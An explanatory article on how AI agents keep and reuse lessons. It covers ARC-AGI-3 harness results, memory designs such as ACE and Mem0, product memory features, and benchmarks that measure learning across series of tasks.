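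More thinking mostly helped with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort. In the Standard runs, the model may have spent much of its thinking reconstructing information it already had a few moves earlier. The costs are consistent with this, since ARC Prize paid $26,098 for the maximum-effort Standard run and $17,332 for the higher-scoring Provider Adapter run.

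The bottom row shows an odd result in the Standard harness, where Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps with reasoning switched off, Astra has to do any working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort it does some of it in private reasoning, which is discarded. Chance may also play a part, since ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. If the first explanation is right, the 96.7% run had little private reasoning to retain, and most of the improvement from 35.2% must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the history.

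At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even a model that could finish the games would need many more actions than a person. It now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which frontier models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

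This is strong evidence that language models can make progress in an unfamiliar environment by means other than brute force. The comparison with people is somewhat less certain, because models could deliberate at length between moves without penalty, while human testers had little financial reason to think a move through when they could just try it. Testers earned their $5 for finishing, however many actions they took.

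Astra wrote its notes in a compressed notation that it made up for each game. In s5i5, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" as part of an ordered plan for two mechanisms, which it identified by colour number. In a separate setup where Astra could run code, it started the maze game tu93 by writing a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats those runs as results for the model and its tools together, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

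Several other models have since come close to the maximum:

| Listed date, 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize lists its results without the harness used for each score. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, so the other high scores may also come from adapters.

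Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 2.55%. It scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, where a solver sees several examples of a grid before and after a change and must infer the rule. Guiomar and colleagues found a similar split in their button game, where models were better at interpreting evidence than at choosing what evidence to gather. But without knowing the harness, it's hard to tell how much of Inkling's low score comes from failing to explore and how much from failing to remember.

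### Which harness is the fair one?

ARC Prize favors a minimal harness mainly because it argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need people to prepare it for each new task. A harness can contain a lot of human problem-solving, in which case the score partly reflects the designers' work. ARC Prize tested this by having researchers build harnesses around three public games and then running them on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87. On bp35 it scored 0% with or without the harness, although at least 10 of the 14 human testers had cleared six or more of that game's nine levels.

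A system can also score well on the public games without learning to play them. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying human solutions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, whose entries are mostly unverified, lists a system called Tycho with 100% on the public games on 29 July, the same day as OpenAI's experiment. Tycho's result may be a real achievement, but readers can't tell from the score alone.

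OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way its developer trained and deploys it. OpenAI's models learn to rely on their earlier reasoning, and they keep it in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent. A harness that discards this reasoning therefore tests the model in a setup that hardly anyone uses.

The Duke result is a good reason to distrust harnesses built for particular games, but it doesn't count against OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing about games. ARC Prize's stronger reply, as reported by The Decoder, is that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes scores comparable. There was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked some features. Even a uniform setup can favour some models if they were trained to remember in different ways.

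The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people also remember what they were thinking one move ago. The Standard harness is useful for testing how well a model chooses what to write down when its notes are all it will have. ARC Prize now reports results from both. Its paper had predicted that developers would build the most general harness ideas into their own products, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. Retained reasoning and compaction are arguably examples.

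Some evidence suggests that a general setup can beat specialised help. ARC Prize (2026) describes The Duck, a small model that plays by writing and running Python and won an open-source contest that ran to the end of June. Its makers, Tufa Labs, found that their hand-built tools made it perform worse. Like the official harness used for Sol, The Duck deletes its oldest messages, but it works in a live Python session, where variables can remain after the messages are gone. Deleting history presumably does less harm when an agent can store what it has learned elsewhere.

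### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI and lists limits of the benchmark. The games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one clean test can settle a question. They are also closed-ended, with a fixed goal that someone designed to be discoverable. The invoicing system, by contrast, might reject an invoice one day because a server is down, and nobody designed it to help the clerk learn how it works.

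The tests also don't require lessons to last beyond one game. ARC Prize describes carrying a lesson from one level to the next as continual learning, but the levels belong to a single run. Astra can keep everything it works out in its context window or its notes for that game, and it starts the next game without either. A score of 99.9% therefore shows excellent in-context adaptation but is not evidence for or against durable learning. The model has to continue without remembering its earlier work only when the harness makes it forget during a game.

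Researchers also can't tell from the score whether a model learned a good strategy, such as testing one control at a time, during play or in training. Developers could train a language model on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, much as DeepMind trained AdA.

ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with the earlier benchmarks. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed that the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colour numbering correctly, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. It concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC-AGI data. It reports no such evidence for Astra. Hidden games protect against memorised solutions, but they can't rule out practice on similar games. The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months would be less surprising if there had been such practice. Practice could still give a model useful habits,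 though they might not help outside turn-based puzzles.

Comparing stateful and stateless runs over a sequence of games could show whether models learn across games. The games share few mechanics by design, so any gain would have to come mostly from a better general approach. The best models already score too close to 100% to improve much on that measure, but they could still use fewer actions.

### Commercial games and text adventures

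Longer commercial games require different skills. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from images of the screen and beat Slay the Spire, a card game in which the cards and opponents vary from run to run. In the same period, it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains part of this gap, and prior knowledge probably explains the rest. Players have written guides to every stage of Pokémon, and a model that has read them has much less to discover.

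Sol also beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ends. That data can't include guides to the game, but it could include material about the first one, and a sequel usually keeps many of the same rules. Knowledge of another game can also hurt, as in ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.5 lost a game by treating it as Breakout.

Text adventures raise the same difficulty. The *'continual learning' directory* on gwern.net lists two 2026 tests of language models on Zork, a 1977 game whose puzzles have had published solutions for decades. A model that does well may therefore be remembering those solutions. Poor performance would be more informative, because it would mean the model was failing to use what it had read, what it had seen during play, or both.

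A long game can be a better test than ARC-AGI-3 of whether an agent keeps its lessons over thousands of actions. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that never resets during play. While it plays, the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and edits its own prompt. The system began Pokémon Red and Emerald with no stored memories or hand-made tools, and reached milestones in the early to middle parts of the games. Karten later used the same approach on ARC-AGI-3.

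## Keeping lessons as notes and retrieved memories

The notes Astra wrote in ARC-AGI-3 helped it only in the game it was playing. To use a lesson in a later task, an agent with fixed weights needs text that outlasts the session and a way to load the relevant part back into its context window.

### One cycle, step by step

The agent that met Error 14 would have to go through six steps to avoid the error the next day:

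1. Act. It enters the supplier's name, then the cost code, and submits the invoice.
2. Receive feedback. The system shows "Error 14". After a few more attempts, an invoice with the cost code first goes through.
3. Write a lesson. The model, or another model reading the log, condenses the episode into a sentence such as "Enter the cost code before the supplier, or you get Error 14."
4. Store it. The harness saves the sentence outside the context window.
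5. Retrieve it. The next morning, the harness loads the whole file, or searches it for entries that seem relevant to the new job.
6. Act again. The weights process the sentence along with the new invoice, and the agent enters the cost code first.

The lesson helps only if the last four steps all work. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four work $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time.

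### What different systems keep

The simplest design keeps the full history. It loses nothing, but the history eventually outgrows the context window, and the agent has to reinterpret it in every session. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes recursive language models, which get around the size limit. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session, and the model searches it with code and calls itself on pieces of it. The commenter reports better results even on texts that fit in the window, although GPT-5 took several times longer to run.

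Other designs save less. Reflexion, an early one, has the agent write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and read that note before trying again. LaMer later trained models to write such reflections well. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) objects that such methods build their context for a single interaction, so knowledge doesn't accumulate. ExpeL, a 2024 system cited in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026), addresses this by drawing general lessons from attempts at many tasks.

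Mem0 extracts small separate facts from conversations, as Microsoft's *Memora* describes it. An agent can then search such facts by similarity. A separate network converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts about similar things point in similar directions. The harness compares the embedding $q$ of the current request with the embedding $m$ of each stored fact,

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\|q\|\,\|m\|},$$

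and shows the model the facts with the highest scores. To take an example with only two numbers per text, suppose the request "Pay the caterer for June" is (0.9, 0.3), the note "The caterer sends its bills in June" is (0.8, 0.4) and the note "Enter the cost code first" is (0.2, 0.9). The note about the caterer scores 0.99 and the one about the cost code 0.51, although only the second would prevent an error. The score measures whether two texts are about the same thing, which isn't the same as whether one is useful for the other.

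In a self-edited notepad, the model decides what to write. Dynamic Cheatsheet, for example, keeps strategies and code snippets from earlier tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) thought that rewriting the notepad was dangerous, so they built on the design in *Agentic Context Engineering*. Their system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of numbered entries, each with counts of how often it has helped and misled the model. An entry might read "No. 14, helpful 6, harmful 1: enter the cost code before the supplier."

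ACE uses the same model in three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which playbook entries were useful or misleading. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons, and the Curator turns them into new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook, updates the counts of useful and misleading marks, and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. Since the model never rewrites the whole playbook, an entry can't disappear just because a summary left it out.

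An agent can also store a skill as a program. For the invoicing system, this could be a function that takes the supplier, amount and cost code and fills in the fields in the right order. In a later session, the agent only has to call the function, so it can't misread the lesson. SkillWeaver (2025) builds up skills for agents that use websites.

| Design | What it keeps | Who decides | What it throws away |
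|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every action and result | No one has to | Nothing, until space runs out |
| Notepad (Dynamic Cheatsheet) | Strategies and code snippets | The model, when it rewrites the pad | Whatever the latest rewrite omits |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | Short separate facts | A model extracts them and a search selects them | The conversation around each fact |
| Reflections (Reflexion, ExpeL) | What went wrong or right, and why | The model, after an attempt | Details that seemed unimportant then |
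| Playbook (ACE) | Numbered entries with counts | The model in three roles, plus fixed merging rules | Near-duplicates |
| Skills | Programs or written procedures | The agent that writes them | Usually the reasons and failed versions |

### What the playbook gained

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE mainly on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps such as email. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, so the lessons did not come from a stronger model. Each score below is the average of two measures of success, each taken on normal and harder tasks.

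| Method | Correct answers available while learning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 42.4% |
| Training examples in the prompt | Yes | 46.0% |
| GEPA, which repeatedly revises the prompt | Yes | 46.4% |
| ACE, playbook from training tasks | Yes | 59.4% |
| ACE, playbook from training tasks | No | 57.2% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learning during the test | No | 51.9% |
| ACE, learning during the test | No | 56.1% |
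| ACE, learning during the test after training tasks | No | 59.5% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise ACE's score of 59.5% against Dynamic Cheatsheet's 51.9%, but ACE started that run with a playbook it had already built on the training tasks. If Dynamic Cheatsheet started with no notes, it is fairer to compare it with ACE's score without that playbook, 56.1%, which cuts ACE's lead from 7.6 points to 4.2. Dynamic Cheatsheet also beat both versions of ACE on one of the four measures averaged to produce these scores.

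The difference between 56.1% and 42.4% matters more here. It comes close to the gain defined at the start, and 13.7 points is a lot. (ACE also spends extra computation on reflecting, which the run without memory doesn't.)

In AppWorld, written lessons helped far more than raw demonstrations. ACE's lessons added 17.0 points, while filling the prompt with training examples added only 3.6. A demonstration shows what worked but not which plausible alternatives would have failed. Much of ACE's advantage seems to come from its basic format. With a single pass through the training tasks and no separate Reflector, it still scored 55.1%, a gain of 12.7 points.

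*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's routine as one of many possible ways to take notes and searches for better ones. An agent tries out procedures for building context, and the procedures evolve along with the context they produce. The paper reports reaching a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs. Of all these designs, it comes closest to improving a meta-strategy through experience, although the strategy is for taking notes.

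### How notes go wrong

An agent can save a wrong lesson as easily as a right one. A notebook would have preserved Opus 4.7's false theory about clicking in ARC-AGI-3 for the next game. The harm shows up in the finance tests by Zhang and colleagues. FiNER asks a model to label items in financial reports with one of 139 types, and Formula asks for calculations. The results for learning during the test were:

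| Method | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, told the correct answers | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, not told | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| ACE, told the correct answers | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE, not told | 67.3% | 78.5% |

Without the correct answers, both systems did worse on FiNER than the same model with no memory. Missing answers do less harm on AppWorld because failing code usually shows some sign of failure, while a wrong label looks just like a right one. ACE counts how often each entry helps or harms, which should eventually expose a bad entry, but only if the harm can be detected. ACE still did well on Formula without the correct answers, so it doesn't always need them. Zhang and colleagues also gave ACE deliberately bad reflections, and it did worse than the version without memory only when every update was fully adversarial.

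A correct lesson can also fail to reach the model. Claude Code keeps a file of notes that the model writes for itself, but Anthropic states that only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes load in each session, so a lesson further down doesn't load automatically. A model can also use a note where it isn't relevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how Kimi K2.5 kept finding ways to mention an irrelevant note about apples, while Claude ignored it.

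A relevant note may have no effect even when it is in the context window. Anthropic describes Claude Code's notes as context, "not enforced configuration", and tells users who need to block an action to have the software block it.

Stale notes are harder to catch because they used to be right. If an update to the invoicing system moves the cost code to the end, the old rule now causes the error it was meant to prevent. The agent may add a new rule without deleting the old one, and according to Anthropic, Claude may then choose between contradictory instructions arbitrarily. Claude Code has a command that looks for such contradictions and for references to files that no longer exist. Once someone notices the problem, they can easily delete the line, whereas a single lesson is hard to find and remove from a network's weights.

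Summaries lose details, sometimes suddenly. Zhang and colleagues followed Dynamic Cheatsheet through a run on AppWorld. After 60 steps, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without notes. They call this context collapse. This is a single case, but any system that rewrites all its notes risks losing them all at each rewrite. Methods that reward short prompts lose details more gradually. In work they cite on generating software tests, the prompts kept shrinking to near-identical advice such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

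Zhang and colleagues therefore want long playbooks and leave the model to pick out what matters. Anthropic, by contrast, advises Claude Code users to keep each instruction file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. Both could be right, because a playbook is partly a reference work, in which most entries don't apply to the current task, while an instruction file contains rules that should always apply. Zhang and colleagues accept that some tasks need only a short note, and that the number puzzle Game of 24 may need only a single rule. Meta Context Engineering built contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

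Some skills may not fit into notes of any length, which was the point of Patel's saxophone example and the chess objection. Zhang and colleagues concede part of this when they say that the playbook won't contain useful insights if no model can extract them from the work. Saving examples might help where descriptions fail, so Patel could keep a file of the paragraphs he rewrote. Saved programs can capture still more skills. An agent that saved a route-finding program like Astra's could solve later mazes without reasoning through them. But no one knows how to write a program that captures an editor's taste.

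### Will stronger models fix this?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that models will continue to improve at keeping and using notes. ChatGPT's early memory stored many irrelevant details, and newer models already use their notes more successfully. Better models would improve every step in the four-step chain above. Raising each step's success rate from 90% to 97% would raise the whole chain's from 66% to 89%.

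OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT are consistent with this. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the company found that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. However, OpenAI had also redesigned the memory system, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from a better model.

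ACE provides a more direct test of the writing step. It remained effective with a much weaker model as Reflector, and a stronger one brought only modest further gains. The quality of the writing therefore doesn't seem to limit performance, at least on AppWorld. How well a model can use the notes it reads may matter more. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* finds that a strong model's notes lose some of their value when a weak model uses them, although the paper's own method reduces the loss.

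Greater ability also can't replace missing feedback. A better model might mark a lesson as a guess when it has no evidence for it, or submit a dummy invoice to test it. That would help with Error 14, but it wouldn't reveal the correct label in a financial report if nothing in the environment does.

### What products store between sessions

Commercial assistants now do much of this by default. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, such as the user's role, projects and preferred style. An older version, which a few organisations still have, summarises conversations every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the topics as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such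 as health or religion. On paid plans, it can also search the full text of past chats, so it may still find details missing from the saved topics.

Claude Code keeps the user's notes separate from Claude's. The user writes instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic suggests adding to it when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. In that case, the user works out the lesson. Claude writes the other file, known as auto memory, which Anthropic intends for corrections, preferences and facts about a project that can't be learned from the code. A rule like "cost code first" would belong there.

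ChatGPT's memory also has two parts. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details the user has asked ChatGPT to remember from information ChatGPT takes from past chats, and says the second part doesn't include every detail. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has selected useful information from the chat history.

OpenAI warns that deleting a chat may not delete the memories saved from it, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

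Meta made memory a main selling point of Muse Wonder, which it released on 12 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) defines the model's "Active Memory" as the ability to carry what matters to a user across conversations and bring back the details relevant to the current task. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said it could carry information across "days, weeks, months", according to The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026). The announcement doesn't explain how the model selects memories or where it keeps them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives more detail about its personal agent, Muse, which is due to run on the new model. The agent and the user's data share a dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off computer in the cloud, and the user can tell Muse to forget particular things.

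Meta's evidence for the feature is Muse Wonder Full's score of 0.86 out of 1 on MemoryBench, a test Meta designed, according to Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder*. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »* describes the test as conversations of 64,000 to 100,000 tokens, full of distractions and of details that contradict or update earlier ones. Another language model grades the answers. The updates make it a reasonable test of how a model handles outdated information. But conversations of that length fit inside many current context windows, so a model that could see the whole conversation might score well without storing anything between sessions. Meta also ran its rivals' models without adapting the prompts or tools to them. Outside researchers could use a benchmark such as the one in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents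 via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026), which tests how agents memorise, update and retrieve information.

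## Tests over sequences of related tasks

An agent may recall every note it has saved and still do no better on its next task. Researchers therefore test whether experience improves an agent's work by giving it a series of related tasks and measuring how much the earlier ones help with the later ones.

Rising scores alone don't show that an agent is learning from earlier tasks, because the later tasks may be easier. Suppose an agent gets 50% of its first ten invoices right and 80% of the next ten. It may have learned the rule about cost codes. But if the second batch came from suppliers with simpler bills, an agent that forgot everything after each invoice could get the same scores. Falling scores don't rule out learning either, because the later tasks may be harder.

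A stateless run of the same agent shows how much of the gain came from memory. If it also scores 50% and then 80%, memory contributed nothing. If it scores 50% and then 55%, memory added 25 points on the second batch. Both runs process the same invoices, so differences in difficulty cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

### Normalized gain

A gain of 0.15 means little if the system had a lot of room to improve, and a great deal if it had almost none. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore divide the gain by the room that was left:

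$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{stateful}} - \bar{r}_{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{stateless}}}.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is a system's average score over the series, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest average score possible. If the maximum is 1.0 and a system scores 0.40 stateless and 0.55 stateful, its normalized gain is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{0.55 - 0.40}{1.0 - 0.40} = \frac{0.15}{0.60} = 25\%.$$

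The system has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. If it had started from 0.80 and reached 0.95, the same increase of 0.15 would have been 75% of the possible improvement. The gain is negative when memory makes a system worse, which happens quite often.

### A database that changes halfway

One of the six domains in Continual Learning Bench is a database of Amazon product reviews. The agent answers 40 questions about it and may run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. The agent gets no description of the database's layout, which abbreviates column names ("vrf" marks a verified purchase) and stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers the layout can count the verified electronics purchases with one query instead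 of the two or three it would need if it started afresh.

After question 20, the designers change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but keep the old one. They also split some dates into year and month, and replace one table while keeping an incomplete copy of it under a new name. An agent that keeps using the old price column gets a plausible but wrong answer.

The other five domains work on similar lines:

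| Domain | Series | What a system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 19 issues in two Python projects | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those silent at the moment |
| Disease forecasting | 20 sets of data from five studies | How patients' traits affect survival, although each study names them differently |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent, two of which return later |
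| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates and price effects in three shops, with one shop's past year visible at a time |

Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that a system with memory should improve at it.

### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of keeping experience. The simplest, full context, leaves the whole history in the context window. The notepad, Mem0 and ACE store selected text instead, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex hold one long conversation and compact it as it grows. The normalized gains, averaged over the six domains, were:

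| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 6.2% ± 3.8 |
| Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 9.4% ± 3.0 |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% ± 5.9 | – |
| ACE | – | 8.6% ± 2.5 | – |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 14.6% | – |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash also gained from full context, by 19.5% and 16.4%. The best result, 25.4%, came from a model with no memory system.

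Asawa and colleagues' results seem to show that plain context often matches or beats dedicated memory systems, a weaker claim than their conclusion that it outperforms them. With GPT-5.4, full context clearly beat the notepad and ACE but tied with Mem0. Full context and Mem0 each cost about $18 per run, compared with $63 for ACE. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full context.

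ACE gained almost nothing on the radio task, which is surprising after its large gains on AppWorld. Full context more than doubled GPT-5.4's score on the same task. Perhaps a playbook of general lessons is poorly suited to a task where the useful knowledge is a growing list of frequencies. On bug fixing, where lessons are easier to put into words, ACE had the highest score of any system.

These results also bear on the dispute over whether notes can preserve what an agent learns. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, the full history helped more than notes the same model made from its own experience, so the model lost something useful when it wrote the notes or read them back. Better note-taking might recover it. The full history has this advantage only while the whole series of tasks fits in the context window. The benchmark accepts systems that update their weights, but the first evaluation didn't include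 any.

### How firm the ranking is

The intervals for the five largest gains all include the range from 21.8% to 23.6%, so the order of the top five could easily change if the test were repeated.

The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat each stateless baseline's score as exact even though each baseline ran only once. The stateful systems each ran five times, except Codex, which has no interval. In poker, for example, GPT-5.4 without memory won 134 big blinds (a unit of betting) in the full-context set-up, 90 in the Mem0 set-up and 81 in the notepad set-up. The hands were the same, and with nothing stored the three set-ups should play about equally well. Their prompts may differ a little, but much of the spread is probably due to chance.

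The averages also combine very different results. In sales forecasting, Sonnet captured about 71% of its headroom with full context. The paper's totals contradict its claim that no full-context system matched Claude Code's 65% there. In disease forecasting, hardly any system learned much. In poker, the notepad cut Sonnet's winnings from 317 big blinds without memory to 115.

The disease forecasting results show why gains should be reported alongside scores. Sonnet with the notepad had the largest gain but also the lowest score. Its forecasts started out very poor and improved to poor, and on average they were still worse than giving every group of patients the same survival rate.

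### Keeping old lessons and learning new ones

Asawa and colleagues split the gain into a part for stability and a part for plasticity. The stability part comes from the first task after each change of conditions, such as question 21 of the database, when the system has only older experience to draw on. The plasticity part comes from the remaining tasks, when it has already seen something of the new conditions:

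$$\hat{g} = \underbrace{f_B\,\frac{\Delta_B}{H}}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{f_W\,\frac{\Delta_W}{H}}_{\text{plasticity}}.$$

Here $\Delta_B$ is the average gain on those first tasks, $f_B$ is the fraction of all tasks they make up, $\Delta_W$ and $f_W$ are the same quantities for the other tasks, and $H$ is the headroom.

Sonnet with the notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. Full context and Claude Code adapted best. ACE and full-context GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, which suggests that most of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions and was lost when those conditions changed.

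I would hesitate to rely much on this split, though the definitions are sensible. The database has only two "first tasks" among its 40 questions, and one is question 1, when there is nothing to remember. The database's stability figure therefore depends on a single question in each run.

The agents' logs show more concretely what goes wrong. In the sales task, one agent twice let its latest result outweigh everything it had seen before. After scoring 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and flattened its five-year forecast to about 228 a year. It then scored 0.936, decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580.

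In the disease task, another agent had already seen most of the relevant patient traits in earlier studies. When a new study left some of those traits out, the agent dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same forecast, even though the earlier studies contained the information it needed.

### Jobs that get harder as they go

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, based on office and technical work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments from one job. In one task, an engineer's company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first finds out which later bug fixes matter to the company. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers, using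 its earlier findings at each stage.

An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and any level it doesn't reach counts as failed. The weights stay fixed. The agent can carry memories and skills through all 120 tasks, but its files and application records last for only one task. The evaluation covered 17 combinations of model and harness, each in two full runs. In the first run, an agent had one attempt at each level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could try once more.

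Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, clearing 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. In the second run it completed all five levels in 28 tasks, or 23.3% of the tasks. Across the 17 combinations, the median improvement from feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 13.2 points, and one combination got slightly worse.

Do these numbers measure learning? The improvement between runs is at least partly the benefit of a second try. A person who resubmits a form after hearing which section was wrong will pass more often, whether or not they do better on the next form. The levels also get harder. A submission has to satisfy every item on a checklist, and the average checklist grows from 18.7 items at level 1 to 36.8 at level 5. If an agent satisfied each item 98% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of passing would fall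 from

$$0.98^{18.7} \approx 69\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.98^{36.8} \approx 48\%.$$

If an agent learned enough to halve its error rate by level 5, it would still pass that level about 69% of the time, the same as level 1, so the pass rates would not show that it had learned.

Looking only at agents that reach each level creates the opposite problem. In the second run, the median chance of passing level 2 after level 1 was 55%, while the chance of passing level 5 after level 4 was 80%. The tasks that remain at later levels are the ones that suited the agent from the start, so the pass rate can rise without any learning. Suppose an agent learns nothing, and passes each level with probability 0.9 in half its tasks and 0.3 in the other half. It passes 60% of tasks at level 1, then 75% of the remaining tasks at level 2 and 84% at level 3, because most of the unsuitable tasks have dropped out.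 Zhao and colleagues give the same warning about their rising figures.

They also note that resetting the harness before each task would measure what retained knowledge adds, but they don't report doing this. Their test also lets an agent start partway up a task with all the necessary files prepared, so it could compare an agent that starts at level 3 with one that worked its way there. This would show whether doing the earlier levels teaches an agent anything beyond the files it produces. So far, the results are good evidence that long professional jobs are difficult for agents, but they are only weak evidence about how well agents learn from those jobs.

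Grading errors may account for some of the difficulty. An AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of checklist items. If its errors were independent and spread evenly, it would wrongly fail at least one item in more than half of flawless 27-item submissions. Errors probably cluster, so the true share should be lower. Agreement on whole levels would be more informative than agreement on individual items.

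The choice of harness made a large difference too. When allowed a second attempt, the same six models cleared an average of 28.2% of levels with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with one called OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may retain lessons better, or its higher score may come from using nearly twice as many tokens.

### Research agents with earlier projects behind them

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that keeps its conversation and files throughout a series of short machine-learning projects with a copy that is reset before each project, starting with a fresh session and an empty workspace. There are nine series of three to five projects. Projects in a series share some useful structure but differ in their data or target. In each project, the agent has a fixed time, usually 30 minutes, to build a model for a task such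 as forecasting electricity use or sorting records into categories. It can write code, run experiments and submit as many solutions as it likes before choosing a final one.

The comparison covers the quality of the first working solution, the quality of the final one and how quickly good solutions appear in between. For this last measure, Qin and colleagues track the best score so far at every moment and average it over the time budget $B$:

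$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \left(\text{best score by time } t\right)\,dt.$$

The score counts as zero until the agent submits something valid. Suppose both copies find a solution worth 80 points and never improve on it, but the experienced copy finds it after 3 minutes and the fresh copy after 12. Their search scores are $80 \times 27/30 = 72$ and $80 \times 18/30 = 48$. The experienced copy leads by 24 points although the final results are identical.

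The real results look a lot like this example. The table shows how many points each agent gained from its earlier projects, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Final score when reset | Gain in search score | Gain in first solution | Gain in final solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
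| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents' search scores improved with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions. Its median improvement was only 1.3 points, so a few projects account for most of its average improvement. Experienced agents' average lead fell from 24 points a quarter of the way through the time budget to 1.2 points at the deadline.

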